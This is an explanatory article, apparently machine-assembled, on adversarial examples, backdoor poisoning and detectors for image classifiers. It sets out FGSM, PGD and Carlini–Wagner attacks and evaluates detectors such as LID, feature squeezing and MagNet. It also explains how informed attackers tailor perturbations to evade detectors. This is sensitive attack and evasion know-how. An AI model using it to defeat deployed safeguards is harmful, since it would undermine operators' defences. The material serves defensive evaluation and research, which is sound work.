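# Detecting Adversarial Examples at Inference Time and at Training Time, and What Detectors Must Know

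## Adversarial examples, poisoned data and three meanings of "white-box"

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, after a machine-learning model has been trained, to make the model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The alteration to a picture is often too small for a person to notice. An attacker can also tamper with the data from which the model learns. Defenders have built detectors for altered inputs. A detector is a rule, applied alongside the classifier or inside it, that accepts an input or rejects it as adversarial. Defenders look for tampering in the training data, the training run or the finished model. How well these defences work depends on what the defender knows about the attack and the model, and on what the attacker knows about the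 defence.

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), two groups found them in 2004 for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two more groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

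### A small change and a wrong answer

Write C(x) for the class that a classifier assigns to an input x, and y for the correct class, and suppose that C(x) = y. An adversarial example is then an input x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three commonly used distances. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget may alter every pixel, provided that no value changes by more than ε. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances perfectly measures what people perceive. Attacks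 can also be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output a particular wrong class.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a human.

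Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed budget ε, the change therefore grows with the number of inputs. For a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels and a budget of 0.25 (on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink), the sum changes by 196m. A simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on clean images had 99% error at that budget, though people could still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Other researchers instead attribute adversarial examples to the models' reliance on features that do not match human perception.

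### The attacks that recur in tests of detectors

Goodfellow and colleagues made the gibbon with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the error, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the result back inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. In their experiments, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final loss values were close together, with no outliers. Another gradient method is therefore unlikely to do much better,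 although gradient methods could still miss a rare point with much higher loss.

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class, instead of working within a fixed limit on the change. It minimises the squared distance ‖x′ − x‖² plus a weighted penalty, which shrinks until the chosen class leads all others by a set margin. With a wide margin, the model misclassifies the resulting examples with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded every time.

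All three algorithms need gradients, which require the model's parameters. An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradients by querying the model many times, or can train a substitute model, attack it, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. The second approach often works because adversarial examples for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

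A defender can try to classify such inputs correctly or try to reject them. Mądry and colleagues took the first approach and trained networks on PGD examples with the correct labels. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, then classified 46% of attacked images correctly. Rejection looked easier, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the turn to detection as a response to the difficulty of correct classification.

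### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. Sometimes the aim is only to make the model worse. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, describes such an attack on a spam filter that learned continuously. The attacker used a blacklisted address to send messages full of ordinary words. The filter took these messages as labelled examples of spam, so its learned model of spam shifted towards legitimate mail.

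A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training, and the trigger is the input pattern that activates it. The first such attack on image classifiers, BadNets, dates from 2017. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that class and then assigns any image with the patch to it. It should still classify images without the patch normally because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a drop in ordinary accuracy could make the classifier useless and could also reveal the attack. Later "clean-label" versions leave the labels unchanged but need more poisoned samples. An attacker who supplies the training code or the finished weights can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

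Adversarial examples and backdoors are easy to confuse because both attacks end with an altered input and a wrong answer, but the attacker does the work at different times. An attacker making an adversarial example takes the model as it is and usually computes a new change for each input. To plant a backdoor, the attacker first picks a pattern and then gets the model to learn it, which ordinarily requires some control over the training data as well as over the inputs the model receives in use. A fixed pattern that fools a model on many inputs does not prove poisoning, because researchers have also computed "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images when added to them, for models that nobody had tampered with.

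### Four places to look

A defender can inspect a system at four points:

- The data before training. Here the defender looks for samples that do not resemble the rest, or whose labels do not fit.
- The training run. The defender can measure what individual samples do to the model as it learns, for instance by leaving out any sample whose addition lowers accuracy.
- The finished model. One method searches for a small pattern that pushes inputs into a single class, a likely trigger. Some methods of this kind do not need the training data, which matters to anyone who has downloaded a model from somebody else.
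- Each input in use. This is where detectors of adversarial examples work.

A backdoor can leave evidence at all four, since the poisoned samples are in the data, the model learns from them, and the trigger has to appear in an input before the backdoor takes effect. An adversarial example made after training, however, leaves no trace in the training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write in *SoK* that attacks on a model in use "do not tamper with the targeted model". Because the attacker has not touched the data, the training run or the weights, inspecting them gives the same result whether or not an attack is coming. The evidence, if there is any, is in the input, in the activations it produces inside the network, or in the series of queries the attacker used to find that input.

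Tests on a finished model can, however, show how easy it is to attack, though they cannot show that anyone has attacked it. Some systems also go on learning from the inputs they receive. Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors of attacks on industrial plants, which operators retrain on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker can corrupt the training data of such a system through its inputs. A training set may also contain adversarial examples because the defender put them there, as Mądry and colleagues did.

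### Three assumptions under one word

Papers on detection use "white-box" for at least three different assumptions. The first, attack access, is that the defender can run the attack algorithm, or has examples made by it, when building the detector. The second, model access, is that the defender can read the protected model's weights, gradients or internal activations. The third is that the attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool the detector and the classifier at the same time.

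None of these implies the others. A firm that rents a classifier over the internet has attack access because it can run PGD on a model of its own, but it cannot read the rented model's activations. The classifier's developer can read every activation but may not have seen the next attack used against it. Neither the firm nor the developer can determine how much the attacker knows by gaining more access.

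The published definitions mostly concern the attacker, and they do not agree. For Carlini and Wagner in 2016, a white-box attacker had complete access to the neural network, in a setting with no separate detector. Miller and colleagues use the term for full knowledge of the classifier and any detector on top of it. Vassilev and colleagues extend it to the whole system, including attacks that take account of the defences. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, divide their white-box threat model in two. A "static" adversary knows the network but is unaware of any detector, while an "adaptive" adversary also knows the detector's internal parameters. They evaluated their detector on static adversaries. For adaptive adversaries, they extended the method and argued that tailoring an attack to it would be infeasible. A reader who saw only the term "white-box" could easily assume that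 the measured results apply to adaptive adversaries.

It is safer to state what the attacker knows than to call an attack "white-box". An uninformed attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place, but may well have all of the classifier's weights. An informed attacker also knows the detector and its parameters. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study also considers an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but does not have the trained detector.

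Researchers disagree about whether informed attackers are realistic. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know the classifier fully, since secrecy is a poor foundation for security, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows the detector fully. They may be right about most attackers. Vassilev and colleagues justify assuming full knowledge on the grounds that it tests a system against the worst case. A detector that works only while it stays secret may still be useful, but its owner ought to know that it depends on secrecy. Miller and colleagues also ask researchers to state the defender's assumptions as explicitly as the attacker's, so that neither side benefits from hidden knowledge in an experiment.

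Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a second neural network to the inner layers of an image classifier and trained it to tell clean images from adversarial ones. This detector needed attack access for the training examples and model access for the activations. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of examples and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, it failed completely, even though the defender had access to both the attack and the model.

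### Counting the alarms

Figures such as 81% and 28% only make sense as a pair. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly rejects. Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that rejects every input reaches 100% on both.

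The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC makes detectors easy to compare, but it includes parts of the curve where no one would operate a detector, such as those with a false positive rate of 40%. Like the true positive rate, it also depends on the attacks in the test set. Robust accuracy with detection is a stricter measure because it covers every change within the budget, not only those that one attack found.

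Even a good pair of rates can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones, and that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. There are also 99,900 clean inputs, and 5% of those is 4,995. The detector raises 5,090 alarms in all, and 95 of them are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

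(TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates.

A better detection rate hardly helps here. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. The false positive rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 5% to a little under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Yet a detector with the original rates has an AUC of 0.95 if one joins its single point on the plot to the two corners with straight lines, and that would look respectable in a table of results. With the rates that Carlini and Wagner measured for Metzen's detector, about one alarm in 350 would be real.

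The consequences of a false alarm depend on what happens to a rejected input. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that sent images it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such images, about 2%. The system flagged uncertain classifications, not adversarial examples specifically, so the match with the calculation above is a coincidence, but the analysts' workload was much the same. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using gradients.

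## Detectors trained on examples of a known attack

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a second classifier to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, using labeled examples of both. Most papers call this a supervised detector, but "known-attack detector" is more informative because what the detector learns depends on which attacks generated the adversarial examples.

Such a detector needs attack access because its training images must be labelled as adversarial or clean. People cannot easily provide these labels, since a good adversarial image looks the same as the original. Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, point out that labelling such images by hand takes time and can introduce errors. In practice, a defender knows that an image is adversarial because they made it or got it from somebody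 who did.

Making adversarial examples to train the detector usually requires access to the protected model, because the standard attacks need its gradients. A defender without this access may attack a substitute model or download a ready-made collection of adversarial images, and hope that these examples resemble the ones the detector will receive in use.

### From an attack to a detector

The work goes in five steps:

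1. Choose the attacks and their budgets.
2. Run the attacks on clean training images. One adversarial copy of each image gives a balanced set, twice the size of the original.
3. Turn every image into the features that the detector will use. These may be the pixels themselves, statistics of the pixels, or the protected network's activations, which again require model access.
4. Fit the detector to predict the label, clean or adversarial. The classifier's own weights normally stay fixed.
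5. Set the threshold. A careful defender picks the cutoff that gives a tolerable false positive rate on clean images held back from training. Many papers simply cut at a predicted probability of 0.5, or report the AUC, which needs no cutoff.

The designs below differ mainly in the third and fourth steps.

### An extra class for adversarial inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, because a classifier would label them correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned for their true class. A two-sample statistical test should therefore separate a batch of adversarial examples from a batch of clean ones. For most of the attacks they tried, 50 examples were enough, but two attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits were harder to detect.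 The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a limited number of pixels chosen one at a time, required at least 100 examples when used on a neural network. An attack on a decision tree altered about one pixel per image, and the test missed it even with 500 examples. The argument shows at most that a difference exists, and that difference may be too small to measure and may vary between attacks.

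A test on batches also cannot identify which inputs an attacker has altered, so Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra output. They trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it using its own training images. Then they trained a new classifier on the clean images with their usual labels and the adversarial images with one additional label, "outlier". Examples from different attacks shared that label, and two-thirds of each training batch was clean.

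The new classifier could put an altered image in the outlier class (detected), in its original class (recovered) or in some other class (an error). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier trained with FGSM examples at a budget of 0.275 detected 99.8% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.2, and slightly more at larger budgets. It detected only 83.8% of JSMA examples and misclassified the other 16.2%.

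The two attacks tested the defence differently. FGSM only moves an image away from its correct class, so the image may well end up in the outlier class. Grosse and colleagues aimed JSMA at the most likely of the ordinary classes, which is closer to what a real attacker would want. They also acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, get past the defence but require more computation.

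Adding the extra class lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8% on MNIST, and from 95.4% to 93.4% on a small medical dataset. The defender must also retrain the classifier, so anyone protecting a model that somebody else supplies cannot use the method.

### A small network on the hidden layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a hidden layer of a classifier. They trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, made an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 training images, and trained the detector on the originals and copies together.

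The best layer to attach the detector to depended on the attack. A middle layer, where the activations were already fairly abstract but kept the image's full spatial resolution, worked best for FGSM and for iterative attacks closely related to PGD. A later layer was better for DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the image crosses it.

The detector was more than 80% accurate against any attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against attacks that cut it below 10%. Half of the test images were adversarial, so guessing would be 50% accurate. A detector with 90% accuracy on such a set may still reject one clean image in ten.

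The training examples can also come from attacks on the detector itself. Metzen and colleagues wrote an attack that follows a weighted mixture of two gradients, one that raises the classifier's error and one that lowers the detector's estimated probability that the input is adversarial. With suitable weights, it reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. They then trained a detector on fresh examples of this attack in every batch, with the weights drawn at random, and its accuracy stayed above 70% regardless of the weighting. This extends attack access to an attacker who knows the detector, but only one who uses the attack the defender has programmed.

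### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A detector can use predefined features instead of learning its own. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how the number of data points around an input x grows with distance. If the points near x lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius around x takes in about four times as many points. If they fill a solid, it takes in about eight times as many, and in m dimensions about 2ᵐ times as many. The LID of x is the m that best fits the growth observed around it.

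The estimator needs only the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ from x to its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, summing over i = 1, …, k.

It works because, when neighbours fill m dimensions evenly, the average of log(rₖ / rᵢ) is about 1/m. Take three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The average logarithm is −0.305 and the estimate is 3.3. Move the first two out to 0.9 and 0.95 and the estimate jumps to 19, because almost all the neighbours now sit at the edge of the ball, as they do in a space of many dimensions. (Three neighbours are far too few for a real estimate.)

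The detector relies on the idea that an attack pushes an input off the region where the clean data lie. The input's nearest clean neighbours are then all at roughly similar distances, which makes its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) high. The defender computes an LID value from the activations at each layer, then fits a logistic regression to these values for clean and adversarial images. The defender needs attack access to fit the regression and model access to read the activations.

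Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under conditions that the original analysis had left out. They reported limits when the adversarial examples differed in confidence, which an attacker can adjust by setting a wider margin in the Carlini–Wagner attack. LID was ineffective when the examples were generated on a different network and transferred to the protected one. This is a problem for a defence because an attacker without access to the model will often attack a substitute.

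### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance from the classes instead of crowding. At each layer ℓ, the defender averages the activations of the clean training images in each class c, which gives a mean μ_ℓc, and computes a covariance matrix S_ℓ that describes how activations spread around those means. With f_ℓ(x) for the activations of an input x, the layer's score is

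M_ℓ(x) = −min_c (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓc)ᵀ S_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓc).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that ordinary inputs score high. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean activations vary little. In one dimension, a point two units from the mean has a squared distance of 4 if the standard deviation is 1, and of 400 if it is 0.1.

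The formula assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a test of this assumption in which assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean gave results comparable to or better than those of the network's own output layer.

Before scoring an input, the defender also uses gradients to shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that brings the input closer to its nearest class. A logistic regression then combines the layers' scores into a single score, α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L.

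The means and covariances come from clean data, and the detector uses attack examples only in the last step, to fit a regression with little more than one weight per layer. The regression is therefore much less able than a neural network to memorise the quirks of one attack, although its weights still reflect the layers at which that attack shows up.

### When the attack changes

A fair test of these detectors uses an attack they were not trained on. Metzen and colleagues ran such a test on images from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance.

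| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterative L∞ | Trained on iterative L2 | Trained on DeepFool L2 | Trained on DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
| Iterative L∞ | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Iterative L2 | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool L2 | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

A detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM and 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on every attack. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalize well to the other attacks, while those trained on iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool. A defender therefore cannot tell from results on one dataset which attack is best to train on for another.

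Recent detectors lose less accuracy on attacks they weren't trained on. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, gradients, edges and texture, and its statistical distance from a set of normal images, then fed these numbers to small standard classifiers. None of the numbers come from the protected model, so the defender needs attack examples but no access to the model. They trained the classifiers on one attack at a time, with 6,000 images per attack, and tested them on the other attacks and on a mixture of all the attacks.

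Their most accurate classifier on the known attack was not the most accurate on other attacks. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 99.75% when both training and testing used FGSM, but averaged 92.4% when the test attacks changed. A support vector machine, which draws a smoother boundary, fell from 97.8% to 97.6%. XGBoost's last few points of accuracy on the known attack seem to have come from details peculiar to that attack.

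Part of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold. When Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost on the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested it on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 89.8% but the AUC was 99.25%. The detector still scored almost every adversarial image higher than almost every clean one, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. A cutoff chosen for a fixed false positive rate on clean images would probably have worked better than one set using the training attack.

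Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, built their detector on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They added small components and fine-tuned them on clean and adversarial photographs of faces from the CelebA-HQ collection. The detector uses CLIP's representation of an image, so it does not need access to the model it protects. They describe the method as modelling natural images, but it is still trained on labelled attacks.

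In one study, detectors trained on each of eight attacks were tested on all eight. A detector trained on FGSM was 99.8% accurate on PGD. On TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition, its accuracy was 94.5% and its macro-F1 score 84.4%. Macro-F1 gives the clean and adversarial classes equal weight, whereas accuracy can stay high despite many errors on the smaller class when one class is much larger. The attacks that were easy to detect were also similar to the training attack, since BIM, PGD and several others in the set are repeated or modified versions of FGSM.

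*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its system records which parts of a network become active for an input and how the weights connect them, and a graph neural network classifies the record. This requires full access to the model, including its weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, the detector was 96.7% to 100% accurate when trained on three attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on three that do not, and when the two groups were swapped.

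Those results deserve some caution. The transfer tests probably used about 60 images each, since accuracies of 96.67% and 98.33% correspond to two mistakes and one mistake in 60. The detector was also more accurate on FGSM when trained without FGSM examples (100%) than when trained only on them (96.75%), which suggests that differences of this size mean little. The perturbation budget was up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the 8/255 common in work on CIFAR-10, and larger changes leave larger traces. Recording one image took 16 to 21 seconds. Ben Hmida and colleagues suggest using the method for audits and investigations after the fact, and note that they did not test attackers who try to evade it.

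### When the budget changes

A detector trained on perturbations of one size usually has more trouble with smaller ones than with larger ones. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones, but not the other way round. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same weakness in a similar detector trained on FGSM and iterative examples.

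Training a detector on the smallest perturbation budget that still fools the classifier does not always work. For the iterative L2 attack on ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector at a budget of 400 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), and it did no better than chance. A detector trained at 1,200 was 78% accurate on the examples made at 400. The small changes were therefore detectable, but the detector could not learn the pattern from faint examples alone. Training on a range of budgets is a sensible precaution, though it requires more computation in the first two steps of the pipeline.

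### When the network or the pictures change

Detectors that take activations as input also depend on the classifier, since upgrading it changes that input. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured how much this harms detection on three small-image datasets, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. Their detector condenses the activations at four stages of a network into four vectors, links the vectors by similarity, and classifies the resulting graph. They trained it for one network using PGD examples, then moved it to another network, in one case one from a different family.

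The detector transplanted to the new network had an average AUC of 0.299 without further training. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. A detector trained from scratch on the new network reached 0.840, and GraphRectify reached 0.877. GraphRectify keeps the part of the old detector that classifies the graph and trains only the part that translates the new network's activations, using the old network's activations for the same image as a guide.

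The figure of 0.299 overstates the effect of changing the network. Every attack in the final tests was also designed to fool the detector, which lowers the scores of adversarial images. Where the layers of the two networks differed in size, the detector transplanted without training also received its input through random weights. The comparison between retraining and adapting is fairer, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far base their argument on it.

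Adapting still requires access to the activations of both networks and PGD examples made against the new one, and the old network has to keep running alongside the new one. With only 1% of the data from the new setting, plain retraining did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.764. The threshold was again a problem, since GraphRectify was only 70.8% accurate at a cutoff of 0.5.

Detectors that take only the image as input avoid this dependence, but they can still do worse when the kind of picture changes. Li and colleagues trained four existing supervised detectors on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The detectors caught an average of 53.7% to 62.3% of attacked images across seven attacks, and the best of the four also rejected about 16% of clean ones. Li and colleagues were arguing for a method that trains on no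 attacks, and may have tuned its competitors less carefully, but the losses are so large that tuning probably doesn't explain all of them.

### Forged perturbations

One way to address a detector's overfitting to the attacks in its training set is to generate more attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, did this using only FGSM, an attack that takes little compute. They ran it on clean images and subtracted the originals to get 1,000 noise samples, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to them. For each training batch, they randomly shifted the distribution's mean and covariance, drew new noise from it, and added the noise to half of the clean images. They trained an ordinary image classifier to separate that half from the rest. This detector needs no access to the target model.

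Wang and colleagues justify the procedure with a theorem. If the noise from every attack is roughly Gaussian and of limited size, then all the noise distributions lie within some distance of the one for FGSM, and enough random shifts will cover the region that contains them. The theorem is weaker than it may appear, because any collection of distributions with bounded means and variances fits inside a large enough region. Covering the region also does not guarantee that one detector can separate everything in it from clean images, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

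The detector performed well in experiments. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, its AUC was between 0.986 and 0.994 on eight attacks absent from training, compared with 0.894 to 0.978 for LID. On faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks, its AUC was 0.9999, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for LID. On CIFAR-10, the AUC stayed above 0.99 when Wang and colleagues replaced FGSM with other starting attacks. It was lower, between 0.90 and 0.92, against attackers who knew the detector. A competing detector that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, did slightly better on several of the gradient attacks, but it took 397 seconds to check 100 images, while this one took about five.

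Attacks that use generative models were harder to detect because they concentrate their changes in fine detail and in the prominent parts of a picture, while Gaussian noise covers the whole picture. Wang and colleagues therefore masked the forged noise so that it remained only near sharp edges in prominent regions. With the mask, the AUC on Diff-Attack, which uses a diffusion model, was 0.922. Without the edge filter it was 0.523, little better than guessing. The detector had not trained on Diff-Attack, but the mask's designers knew what such attacks look like. Forging noise reduces the number of attacks that a defender has to run, but the designer has to supply some of the knowledge of attacks that would otherwise come from the training set.

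## Detectors built from clean data alone

A defender can build a detector without attack examples by modelling clean inputs and rejecting inputs that don't fit the model. Researchers call such detectors "unsupervised" or "attack-agnostic". The defender chooses a score s(x) that should be low for clean inputs, sets a threshold t using clean images held back from training, and rejects x if s(x) > t. With 10,000 held-back images and a false positive rate of 5%, t is just below the 500 highest scores.

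The false positive rate will stay near 5% in use as long as clean inputs keep resembling the held-back images. Clean data can't guarantee the detection rate, because it depends on whether attacks raise the score. To choose a score, a defender therefore needs some idea of what attacks do, and researchers usually compare candidate scores by running attacks. Particular attacks can therefore still influence the design of a detector fitted only to clean data.

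### Simplifying the image

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplified each image with "squeezers" and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. One squeezer rounds every pixel to fewer levels. With only two levels, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1, so a shift of 0.3 doesn't change the rounded value of a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes most of those changes. A third squeezer averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

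Let g(x) be the classifier's list of class probabilities for x, and let q₁, q₂, … be the squeezers. The score is the largest change that any squeezer causes:

s(x) = maxⱼ ‖g(x) − g(qⱼ(x))‖₁.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, so the score runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.85 for dog and 0.05 for ship. Rounding the pixel values changes these to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, a total change of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.40. Median smoothing changes the original probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a total change of 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40. The score is the larger of the two totals, 1.40. This exceeds 1.14, the threshold that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so the detector rejects the image. For a clean photograph of a cat, the squeezer with the larger effect might only change the probabilities from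 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04, so the photograph scores 0.16 and passes.

A threshold of 1.14 is high. Simplifying the image changes the prediction by more than that for about one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, because a handwritten digit loses almost nothing when its greys are removed.

On MNIST, the best combination of squeezers caught 98% of successful adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 4% of clean images. The corresponding figures were 85% and 5% on CIFAR-10, and 86% and 8% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 detector caught every L2 Carlini–Wagner example but only 21% of FGSM examples, although FGSM is an older and cruder attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's changes are large enough to survive squeezing. The method therefore assumes that perturbations are small and fragile. It uses only the model's output probabilities. Xu and colleagues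 set the threshold from clean images alone, but they picked the squeezers by their results on eleven attacks.

Xu and colleagues tested an informed attacker on MNIST only, using an attack by Warren He and colleagues that adds the detector's score to the Carlini–Wagner objective. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 68% of digits. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, its success rate fell to 1%. Clipping a finished attack is weaker than searching within the limit from the start, so the 1% probably understates how often an informed attacker could succeed.

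### Reconstructing the image

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, replaced the hand-picked squeezers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input by way of a simpler internal representation. Trained only on clean images, it should copy clean images well and other images badly. The first score is the reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ,

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy and p is 1 or 2. A larger p gives more weight to the worst errors on single pixels.

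Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error but still lose their wrong label when copied. A second score therefore compares the classifier's probabilities for the image, P, with those for the copy, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q).

This is close to feature squeezing with the autoencoder as the squeezer. However, a confident classifier can give almost all the probability to one class both before and after copying, which hides changes in its raw outputs. MagNet therefore divides the raw outputs by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. If two classes have raw outputs of 20 and 5, the first gets a probability above 0.999999. At a temperature of 10 it gets 0.82, which makes changes in the raw outputs easier to detect.

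MagNet reconstructs each image that passes its detectors, which removes some small perturbations, and sends the copy to the classifier. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial image as handled if MagNet rejected it or classified the copy correctly. MagNet handled 92% to 100% of images from ten attacks on MNIST and 76% to 100% on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. Some of the attacks were weak, and the weaker of the two FGSM attacks on MNIST left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate.

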